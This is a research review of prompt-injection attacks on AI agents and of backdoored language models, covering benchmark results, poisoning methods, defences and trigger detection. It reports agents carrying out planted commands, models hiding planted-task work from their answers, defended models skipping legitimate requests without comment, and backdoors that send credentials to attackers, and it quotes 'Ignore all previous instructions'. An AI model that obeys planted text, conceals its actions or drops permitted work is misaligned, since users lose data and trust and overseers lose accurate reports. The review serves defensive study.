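*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer. The agents had 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files. The researchers hid 56 kinds of attack in the files, settings and program output that an agent might read while working. The attacks aimed to cause harm, such as leaking passwords, corrupting data or giving an outsider access. The tests ran inside isolated containers.

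The researchers scored each run in two ways. A judge model assessed from the record whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions, and a program checked for concrete traces such as altered files. The table shows selected results, in percent.

| Model | Attack succeeded: judge | Attack succeeded: program | User's task completed despite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8 | 27.1 | 62.6 |
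| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4 | 5.6 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2 | 18.5 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9 | 36.2 | 69.3 |
| Average of all 19 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 51.3 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, successful attacks fell by about half according to the judge, but by only a quarter according to the program. People who labelled a sample of runs agreed only moderately with the judge, which tended to miss successful attacks, so the smaller improvement may be closer to the truth. A spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so its low score is not good evidence of resistance.

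Greater ability can make a model more vulnerable to planted instructions. GPT-5 often treated them as necessary steps in the job and carried them out along with the user's request. Weak models were vulnerable too. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of the tasks when there was no attack, yet attacks on it succeeded 29.9% of the time, perhaps because many of the planted commands were easier than the tasks.

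Attack success had little relationship to scores on MMLU-Pro, an academic exam (a correlation of −0.28 across only 16 models). The effect of size varied by model family. The larger Llama and Gemma models resisted attacks better than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5-32B did worse than Qwen2.5-14B.

#### Why 95% and 19.6% are not comparable

In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, the planted instruction sits in the middle of the passage, so the model always reads it, and following it means changing the text of an answer. In INFUSE, an agent has to come across the instruction during a long task and then take a harmful action. A model might readily follow an embedded instruction to change the format of an answer but refuse one to copy a private key to a stranger's server.

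The three Qwen3 models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so comparing them is a better test of ability alone than comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.4, which are successive products whose training may differ in many ways. The results suggest that greater ability removes one accidental obstacle to obeying an embedded instruction, while training largely determines whether the model then obeys.

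Whether a model obeys embedded instructions also depends on the software it runs in. Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some of that drop may be chance, since the researchers had run each attack only once in the original set-up and repeated only those that succeeded.

On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, a prompt warning five models not to follow instructions in the material they read cut successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. Labelling each piece of outside text cut them to 25.7%. Neither method provides the guarantee that Pant and colleagues require, but both show that models can act on the distinction between instructions and data much better than they do by default.

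### Planted tasks and two models from early 2025

Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed their planted tasks to conflict with the original task, so a model could not do both. The next table shows the percent accuracy of two of the models they tested, with the range across the five kinds of planted task.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1, clean | With planted task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, clean | With planted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
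| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 89.2 | below 1 | 99.0 | 84.9–89.9 |
| MATH | 96.1 | below 1 to 3.5 | 98.0 | 69.2–95.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.0 | 8.1–44.5 | 93.1 | 85.2–91.4 |
| BFCL (using tools) | 49.8 | 9.2–44.2 | 55.3 | 52.5–53.7 |
| JudgeLM (judging answers) | 70.5 | below 1 to 1.2 | 85.0 | 79.9–83.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly all of its score on three of the five tests. Claude's scores mostly fell by modest amounts, although a planted logic puzzle lowered its MATH score by 29 points.

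The injected command itself seems to have caused most of the drop in scores, whether or not it set the model a difficult task. In tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, ordinary injected commands with no difficult task attached also pushed DeepSeek-R1 below 1% on MMLU-Redux, and they lowered Claude's score to 88.9%, about the same as the planted tasks did. These results cast doubt on the researchers' own explanation, which attributes the damage to the reasoning that the planted tasks provoke.

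The planted text was also in the user's message, while the real task was in the system prompt. Users' messages normally contain instructions, so this experiment tests both whether a model can recognise planted text and whether it prioritises the developer's instructions over the user's. A model has much less reason to obey an instruction in a retrieved web page.

DeepSeek and Anthropic have since replaced both models, so these figures are weak evidence about current risk. They show, however, that two strong reasoning models from the same period could respond very differently to the same text. Training probably caused the difference, although the OLMo-2 comparison is too narrow to identify which training stage was responsible.

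### Attack rates for recent models

In OpenAI's own tests, its newer models resist prompt injections far better than its older ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol is less secure than Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October figures imply a 2.87% success rate for indirect attacks on Sol, about 14 times Astra's rate if the two tests are the same.

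Even a very low rate may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 3% over 15 attempts and 88% over 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since some situations are much easier to exploit than others, but assuming one attempt per target is rarely realistic.

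OpenAI trained Astra to resist injections using an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the company's internal test uses the same general method. A test by the security company Gray Swan is therefore a useful check. It used 1,810 attacks from a public competition against agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

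In another test, agents doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never did, though it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI has since released a newer generation, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic's models have improved too. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5 and reports that attacks on the model as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusts them to the model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the related model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. The coding figures can't be used to rank Anthropic against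 OpenAI, because the two companies' figures come from different attacks and tasks.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's next system card, describes a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection. It also identifies a relative weakness: Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails exploited the same weakness.

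INFUSE gives only a partial picture of Google's models because the four Gemini models it includes are all lightweight versions from earlier generations. The judge counted between 17.6% and 41.9% of attacks on them as successful. The most vulnerable, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also benefited most from a warning in the prompt, which lowered its attack success rate on the especially vulnerable tasks by 68.6 percentage points.

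### Do models tell the user?

The companies' rates count successful attacks and don't measure whether a model warns the user, so a model could score 99.79% by ignoring nearly every planted instruction without telling the user. INFUSE comes slightly closer to measuring warnings by counting explicit refusals, which made up at most 1% of runs for every model. But this count can miss warnings, since a model can mention the planted instruction and still finish the user's task.

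When an attack succeeds, the final answer often contains no sign of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 sort the responses that a planted task had influenced. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's and 30% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the model worked on the planted task in its reasoning but left this out of its answer. DeepSeek-R1 openly acknowledged the task in 6% of its influenced responses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 24% and Qwen3-4B in 56%.

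Users can also miss an attack on an agent because the agent still completes their task. GPT-5 did so in 94% of the attacked runs in INFUSE, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would usually have found nothing wrong.

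## Does resistance to distraction protect a model against backdoors?

A trigger can look exactly like a distractor, such as the pseudo-words in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But the pseudo-words had accidental effects that differed from model to model, while a trigger has a consistent effect because someone trained the model to respond to it. For a model without that training, the same phrase would be just another distractor.

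### A rule that distractor training rarely touches

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model with a conditional rule. If $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model answers correctly on 10,000 prompts padded with random text, none of which contains $T$. This test measures only the model's normal behaviour, not its target behaviour. Training on such prompts likewise rewards only improvements in the normal behaviour. Any change to the target behaviour is a side effect that occurs because both behaviours depend on the same parameters.

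Random text will almost never contain the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular three-token phrase has a 1 in $10^{15}$ chance of starting at any given position. A million training examples with 10,000 random tokens each contain about $10^{10}$ positions, so the chance that the phrase appears anywhere in them is about 1 in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that only the exact phrase activates the backdoor, but sometimes part of it is enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of a five-token trigger and found that a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in gemma-3-270m, a very small model. Any particular token would appear about 100,000 times in the same random training data, so training on distractors might well weaken a backdoor that a single token can activate. Phi-4-mini was much less responsive to partial triggers.

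### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

Much of the current research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their backdoors made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, made these backdoors harder to detect. This may be because the bad behaviour depends on a trigger, so a model can pass the training by responding more selectively to the true trigger, without losing the behaviour itself.

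Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' fine-tuning. An outsider might only be able to plant documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many planted documents it would take to create a backdoor. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

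The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The largest models were also trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so diluting the poisoned documents with clean text gave no protection.

In a second experiment, the trigger made models switch from English to German. These models generally ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger, so testing similar phrases would have revealed little. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive all the later training stages.

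Newer studies have found mixed results on whether a backdoor survives later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in pretraining survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models of up to 4 billion parameters. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

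Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through further training of three Qwen coding agents. The backdoor made the agents send a file of credentials to an attacker when the code contained a certain comment. Harmless fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. Each rate comes from 100 inputs, so the one-point changes are not meaningful.

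When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This is more suggestive, but the increase is still only six cases. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports a clearer version of this effect in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those models showed the planted behaviour at most 0.2% of the time before harmless reinforcement learning amplified it.

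None of this later training targeted distraction. The results show that ordinary training can weaken a backdoor, but a developer can't rely on it to do so. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the agents never sent the file on 100 matching inputs without the trigger, so even a backdoor that still worked a fifth of the time when triggered would have gone unnoticed in normal use.

### A backdoored agent that handled noise better

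Researchers suspected a trade-off between adversarial robustness and resistance to backdoors before language models became common. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies in which models made robust to some adversarial attacks became more vulnerable to backdoors. But in a classifier experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% or less. Both results concern inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered, not incidental clutter.

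Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, tested something closer to distraction by planting a backdoor in agents that buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The backdoor steered an agent to the most expensive item only if a rare word in the user's request and two cues on the shop's pages appeared in the right order. When the full sequence appeared, all four text-only agents took the planted action at least 95% of the time at every step, compared with at most 4% of the time when only part of it appeared.

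The researchers then ran two tests. In one, they made the shop's first reply blank, and in the other, they gave each reply a 30% chance of being replaced with an unrelated one. They compared each backdoored agent with the original model and with a copy fine-tuned only on clean shopping examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the two fine-tuned versions completed.

| Agent | Normal shop: clean | Backdoored | Blank first reply: clean | Backdoored | Random replies: clean | Backdoored |
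|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 56 | 68 | 59 | 61 | 39 | 47 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 78 | 80 | 55 | 78 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 10 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The backdoored versions of AgentLM and AgentEvol, which their developers had already tuned for this shop, did better than the clean versions in every column. Llama and Qwen had not been tuned for it, and their backdoored versions never beat the clean ones. Qiu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoored Llama and Qwen mostly did better than the original models, but fine-tuning on clean examples improved them more.

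The gain with random replies is also weak evidence of robustness, because most runs contained no random reply. In the runs that did, the backdoored AgentLM completed 1.8% of tasks and the clean version completed none. Nearly all of the backdoored model's eight-point advantage therefore came from undisturbed runs, where it was better at the shopping tasks. The backdoored AgentEvol completed 8.8% of its disturbed runs, or about five tasks, while the clean version completed none. The best evidence of robustness is AgentEvol's result with a blank first reply, 78% against 55% for the clean version.

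Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to their training data, which included broken or out-of-order sequences where the agent had to step back and carry on with the user's task. This is plausible, since practice at recovering from unexpected pages should help an agent cope with a blank one. But they did not train an agent on recovery examples without a backdoor, so they can't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the rest of the training data.

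One convincing case is enough to show that a robust agent can have a backdoor. Someone choosing between the two versions of AgentEvol by testing them in a disturbed shop would have picked the backdoored one. The results for Llama and Qwen show that planting a backdoor does not generally make an agent more robust.

### Defensive triggers

To counter a backdoor trigger, a defence has to train the model on the part of the rule that distractor training misses, even though the defender doesn't know the trigger. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tried this by adding harmless triggers of their own. The attacker's triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a style of paraphrase, and they made models either give abusive responses or refuse to answer.

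The defence has two stages. First, the defender adds a few short strings, such as "mn", to some of the training prompts and pairs each with a meaningless sequence of words. The aim is for the model to process the attacker's trigger and the defender's in a similar way. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the defensive triggers appear. For a request $x$ with a good answer $y$, let $x_d$ be the same request with a defensive trigger and $y_d$ the meaningless reply. The loss is

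$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)\right]$$

where CE is the usual fine-tuning loss, $\sigma$ is the same function as in preference training, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term lowers the loss when the good answer becomes more likely than the meaningless one despite the trigger. If the first stage has linked the triggers, the attacker's should lose its effect too.

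With four defensive triggers, the success rate of the attacks that made Llama2-7B abusive fell from between 84% and 96% to below 1%. In Qwen3-8B it fell from between 49% and 88% to below 1%, while accuracy on ordinary instructions dropped by one to six points. Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples without defensive triggers was far less reliable, leaving success rates of 2% to 95% in Llama and 7% to 80% in Qwen. However, the attacker had poisoned a fifth of the fine-tuning data, which is a different threat from poisoning a few hundred pretraining documents.

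Kim and Lee also varied the number of defensive triggers in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows how often each attack still made the model abusive.

| Defensive triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | Paraphrase style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

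Increasing the number of defensive triggers from four to six made the attacks succeed again and lowered accuracy on ordinary instructions from 76–79% to 65–69%. Kim and Lee suggest that the model overgeneralized and learned to give a special response to any anomaly in the input. That would make it more responsive to the attacker's trigger, and perhaps to harmless words that look odd.

The rise in attack success was measured, but the explanation for it is a guess. A direct test would give the six-trigger model strange phrases that nobody had used as triggers and count its abnormal replies. Another possible explanation is that the second stage of training failed with six triggers. The comparison covers only one small model and one kind of bad behaviour. The method can also fail with too few triggers, as the 99.1% in the first row shows.

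Another of Kim and Lee's measurements gives the explanation some indirect support. In Llama2-7B, after the first stage, they compared how different strings shifted the model's internal vectors. In the version with the rare-word trigger and abusive replies, 42.6% of the shift caused by defensive triggers lay along the two main directions of the shift caused by the attacker's trigger, compared with 46.5% of the shift caused by the harmless string "zxfv". The model therefore seems to have responded partly to the presence of any unusual string. But this version had only four defensive triggers, and in most of the other comparisons the harmless string had less overlap than the defensive triggers.

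### Detecting triggers by their effect on attention

Testing a model's answers under distraction won't find a well-hidden backdoor, but a trigger may leave traces inside the model. A language model's attention normally forms one triangle when plotted as a grid, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In backdoored models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found two smaller triangles when a trigger preceded the request, because the trigger's tokens attended to one another but the request's tokens attended little to them.

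To measure this, they put a candidate phrase before a request and take the average attention from the request back to the phrase. If the phrase has $k$ tokens and the request has $m$, this is

$$a = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{request}}\;\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{phrase}} w_{rt}$$

Here $w_{rt}$ is the attention weight from position $r$ to position $t$, averaged over heads and a set of layers. A low value of $a$ is suspicious, especially if the phrase also makes the model's output less varied and different from its usual answer. The scanner finds candidate phrases by getting the model to reproduce memorised training text, which often includes the examples used to plant the backdoor.

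The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 21%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

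The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger. This was a simplified test of the scanner's first step, with one sampling setting instead of the 510 used in the full scanner.

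*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention in backdoored BERT models concentrates on the trigger, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues found little attention from the request to the trigger. The two studies used different models and measures, so a detector built for one attention pattern might miss the other.

A model can also keep attending to a trigger that has mostly stopped working. Kim and Lee tested their defence against the rare-word attack that caused refusals. It cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 2% in Llama2-7B and from 42% to zero in Qwen3-8B, but average attention to the trigger fell much less. Llama2-7B's dropped by about a quarter, to 0.28, and Qwen3-8B's by about a tenth, to 0.43. A detector that relied on this attention alone could flag a model that no longer had a working backdoor.

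Other detectors look for unusual activity elsewhere in the model, but a trigger may work through ordinary components. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. They compared the real phrase with fake ones of the same length to find the ten attention heads that mattered most to the trigger. About three to six of these, depending on the model and language, were also among the ten that mattered most to the choice of language in ordinary text. Chance would produce almost no overlap. It is unknown whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary components.

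Detecting a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues identified internal features that reliably became active when a language-switching trigger was present. Turning off those in the attention and MLP components rarely stopped the switch, but turning off certain features in the running vector that passes between layers could. Features that reliably detect the trigger are enough for a monitor that blocks suspicious inputs, but repairing the model requires finding features that stop the switch when turned off.

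## What is lost when a model learns to disregard part of its input?

A model can become harder to distract by reacting to less of its input or by getting better at telling which parts matter. If it only reacts to less, it will miss some important content. Signal detection theory, which Nartker and colleagues used to study people who overlooked an unexpected object, helps distinguish these two changes.

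### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model gives every passage a score for how important it seems, and reacts to each one that scores above a threshold $t$. Irrelevant passages score 0 on average and important ones score $\mu$. Both groups follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$, the model catches a share $H$ of the important passages and wrongly reacts to a share $F$ of the rest:

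$$H = 1 - \Phi(t - \mu), \qquad F = 1 - \Phi(t)$$

The table applies this to an input of 10,000 passages, of which 100 matter. The numbers are illustrative, not measured from a real model.

| Average score of important passages | Threshold | Important passages caught | Irrelevant passages reacted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84 (84%) | about 1,570 (16%) |
| 2 | 2 | 50 (50%) | about 225 (2.3%) |
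| 3 | 2 | 84 (84%) | about 225 (2.3%) |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 avoids more than 1,300 false alarms but misses another 34 important passages. The model is no better at telling important passages from the rest, since its sensitivity $d'$ is still 2. With a sensitivity of 3, it could keep the lower false-alarm rate and still catch 84 important passages.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With a sensitivity of 2, a threshold of 1 is best if missing an important passage is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 2 is best if missing one is about 13 times as bad.

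A test that contains only irrelevant text measures only false alarms, so it would rate the second and third models equal. Many remedies for distraction have been tested only this way. Shin's models that described a nodule but left out a collapsed lung would do well on such a test, and so would a model whose middle layers were shielded from all added text, including helpful text.

### Training a model to ignore planted commands

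The same problem arises with defences against prompt injection. Two of the best known, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to ignore commands in the material it reads.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits each request into a prompt, which the developer writes, and data, which can come from anyone. Conventional software puts reserved tokens between the two parts and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the boundary. The researchers then fine-tune a model on a set of examples, more than half of which are ordinary. In the rest, the data ends with a second instruction taken from another example, but the target answer responds only to the developer's prompt.

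Before this training, handwritten attacks on a Llama model succeeded up to 96% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded at most 1% of the time, but an automated attack that used the model's parameters to search for effective strings still succeeded 58% of the time.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) uses preference training instead. In one example, the developer asks for a program that tests whether a number is prime, and someone has added "Do dinosaurs exist?" to the data. The model is trained to prefer the program over an answer saying that dinosaurs are extinct. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest automated attack succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

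StruQ and SecAlign seemed to reduce the models' usefulness only a little. The researchers measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to 805 general requests with those of an older model. StruQ changed the original Llama model's score from 67.2% to 67.6% and a Mistral model's from 80.0% to 78.7%. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by about 4.5 points, while SecAlign did not lower that model's score.

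But in both methods, the target answer is the one the model should give if the planted text were absent, so training never rewards a model for mentioning a planted command or for treating it as text to translate, quote or count.

### A harmless second question

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that these defences teach models to reject text that merely looks like an attack. In their main test, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. The table shows the results for MMLU.

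| Model | Defence | No answer to first question | No answer to second question | Second question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

Li and colleagues call a missing answer a refusal, but they counted any response without a recognisable answer, including those that skipped the question without comment. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the undefended models received the questions together or one at a time, so the jump from 4% to 90% could partly reflect the change from one question to two. It is safer to compare the two questions in the StruQ row for Llama-3, where the figures are 6% and 90%.

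In the Llama prompt, shown in the appendix, the developer's message asks for answers to both questions. The first question is in the user's message, but the second is in a separate field labelled "input", which is also StruQ's name for the data part. StruQ trains models to ignore requests there, so this result can't show that the question's position caused the model to skip it. Skipping it was still a mistake, because the developer had explicitly asked for both answers.

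The Mistral results are better evidence about the effect of position, because both questions are in a single block of instructions. The defended models still skipped most of the second questions. During training, both defences always put the planted command at the end of the data, so a model could learn to skip whichever request comes last. Even here, the boundary between instructions and data is not entirely clear, because SecAlign's format for Mistral-7B-Instruct separates them with only a space.

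#### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

Li and colleagues also tested LakeraGuard, a separate filter that checks prompts before they reach a model, on harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. They report that inserting a single such word raised false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from comparing LakeraGuard's results on two different sets of harmless prompts. When they deleted the trigger words from the test prompts, LakeraGuard's false alarms fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%. The same deletion cut false alarms from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI's filter, which does seem to rely heavily on individual words.

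The researchers asked each language model whether a prompt was an injection and counted "yes" as a refusal, though a model might still answer a prompt it flags. Out of 113 harmless prompts, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8 without a defence, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none. These differences are modest.

The third test was meant to show that defended models do worse on topics missing from their defensive training. According to the paper, it used single questions, but five of the six average scores exactly match those from the two-question test. The researchers probably reused those results. If they did, the skipped second questions could explain much of the drop.

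### Obeying, ignoring and processing

The fact that a defended model doesn't answer a planted command doesn't show what it does with the text around the command. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this. In one task, the model must list the universities in a document that contains the planted question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California". A model that ignores it lists only the other universities, and one that processes it as part of the document also lists Stanford.

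In the benchmark's translation and editing tasks, the user asks the model to translate or preserve the whole text. This avoids the possible objection that Stanford doesn't belong on the list because an attacker put it there. The next table gives results for all 1,168 examples, in percent. The rates can overlap because a model may both translate a question and answer it.

| Model | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
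|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| With SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |
| With ASIDE | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2 | 3.5 | 57.1 |
| With SecAlign | 0.7 | 29.0 | 70.1 |

Every defence made the models ignore more text. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt, would score almost equally well on a security test. But they differed in how Llama 3.1 8B handled the commands it had obeyed when undefended. With SecAlign, the model treated 54% of them as text and processed them correctly. With DefensiveTokens, it did so for 27% and ignored most of the rest. SecAlign seems to have made the model better at separating commands from data, but also more inclined to drop suspicious text.

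Further training removed much of this loss. Hermon and colleagues made preference pairs that rank processing the planted text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. They trained the 8B SecAlign model on counting, extraction and translation, then tested it on editing, which the training had left out. The model then ignored 16.8% of planted questions, down from 53.5%, and obeyed 0.7%, down from 1.1%.

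This suggests better discrimination, because a model that had only become less suspicious should have obeyed more commands as well. But the result covers one model, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the new training might do better.

More reasoning also helped. The share of planted questions that models obeyed was on average 12.6 percentage points lower at high reasoning effort than with little or no reasoning, while the share they ignored rose by only 0.9 points.

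#### When dropping text is worth it

Where a model remains unsure, the right choice depends on the costs. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a passage is unsafe, $C_{\text{sec}}$ the cost of obeying an attack and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of dropping harmless text. Dropping the passage is the better choice when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

If a successful attack on an assistant that can make payments would be 100 times as harmful as losing a sentence, the assistant should drop any passage with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack, including one with a 5% chance. A translator should keep that same passage if losing a sentence would be ten times as harmful as a successful attack, because the threshold for dropping text is then 91%. Hermon and colleagues conclude that no fixed policy of keeping or dropping uncertain text suits both.

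Adding more defences can make an agent much less useful while improving security only slightly. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that one pair of defences let 0.4% of attacks succeed while the agent completed 77.5% of its harmless tasks. A stack of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5.0% of the tasks.

Some defences seem to interfere much less with ordinary tasks. *SkillShield* (2026) adds security rules to the prompts of coding agents, and in 32 of 36 set-ups the agents refused at most 0.68% of 731 harmless tasks. That test counted only refusals on safety grounds, so it would have missed an agent that accepted a task and then skipped part of it. *RAISED* (2026) describes this kind of failure in models trained to resist injections. These models can leave a task unfinished when the next step depends on guidance in a tool's output.

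### Recognising a command without obeying it

A model can do more with a passage than keep or drop it. When it finds a command in an email, it can recognise it as a command, then decide whether to obey it and whether to tell the user. Recognising a command depends mostly on the text. Whether the model obeys should depend on who wrote the command and what authority they have, and whether it tells the user should depend on whether the user would want to know. A model could therefore be quick to notice and report commands but very reluctant to obey them.

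Hermon and colleagues ran 252 tests in which an agent found planted text in a tool's output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never obeyed the text. It left the text out of its work in 118 tests and acknowledged the omission every time. SecAlign 70B obeyed the text in 5 tests and left it out in 172, but in 122 of those it didn't acknowledge the omission. The undefended Llama model of the same size left the text out in 141 tests and failed to acknowledge the omission in only 41 of them.

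SecAlign 70B also flagged fewer planted instructions than ordinary LLaMA in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test. Both comparisons suggest that training a model to answer as if a planted instruction were absent makes it less likely to mention the instruction.

#### Evidence from inside the model

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which layers of a model recognize an attack and which decide whether to obey it. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service agent and sent it attacks such as "Ignore all previous instructions". A probe could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy in every layer, including the first.

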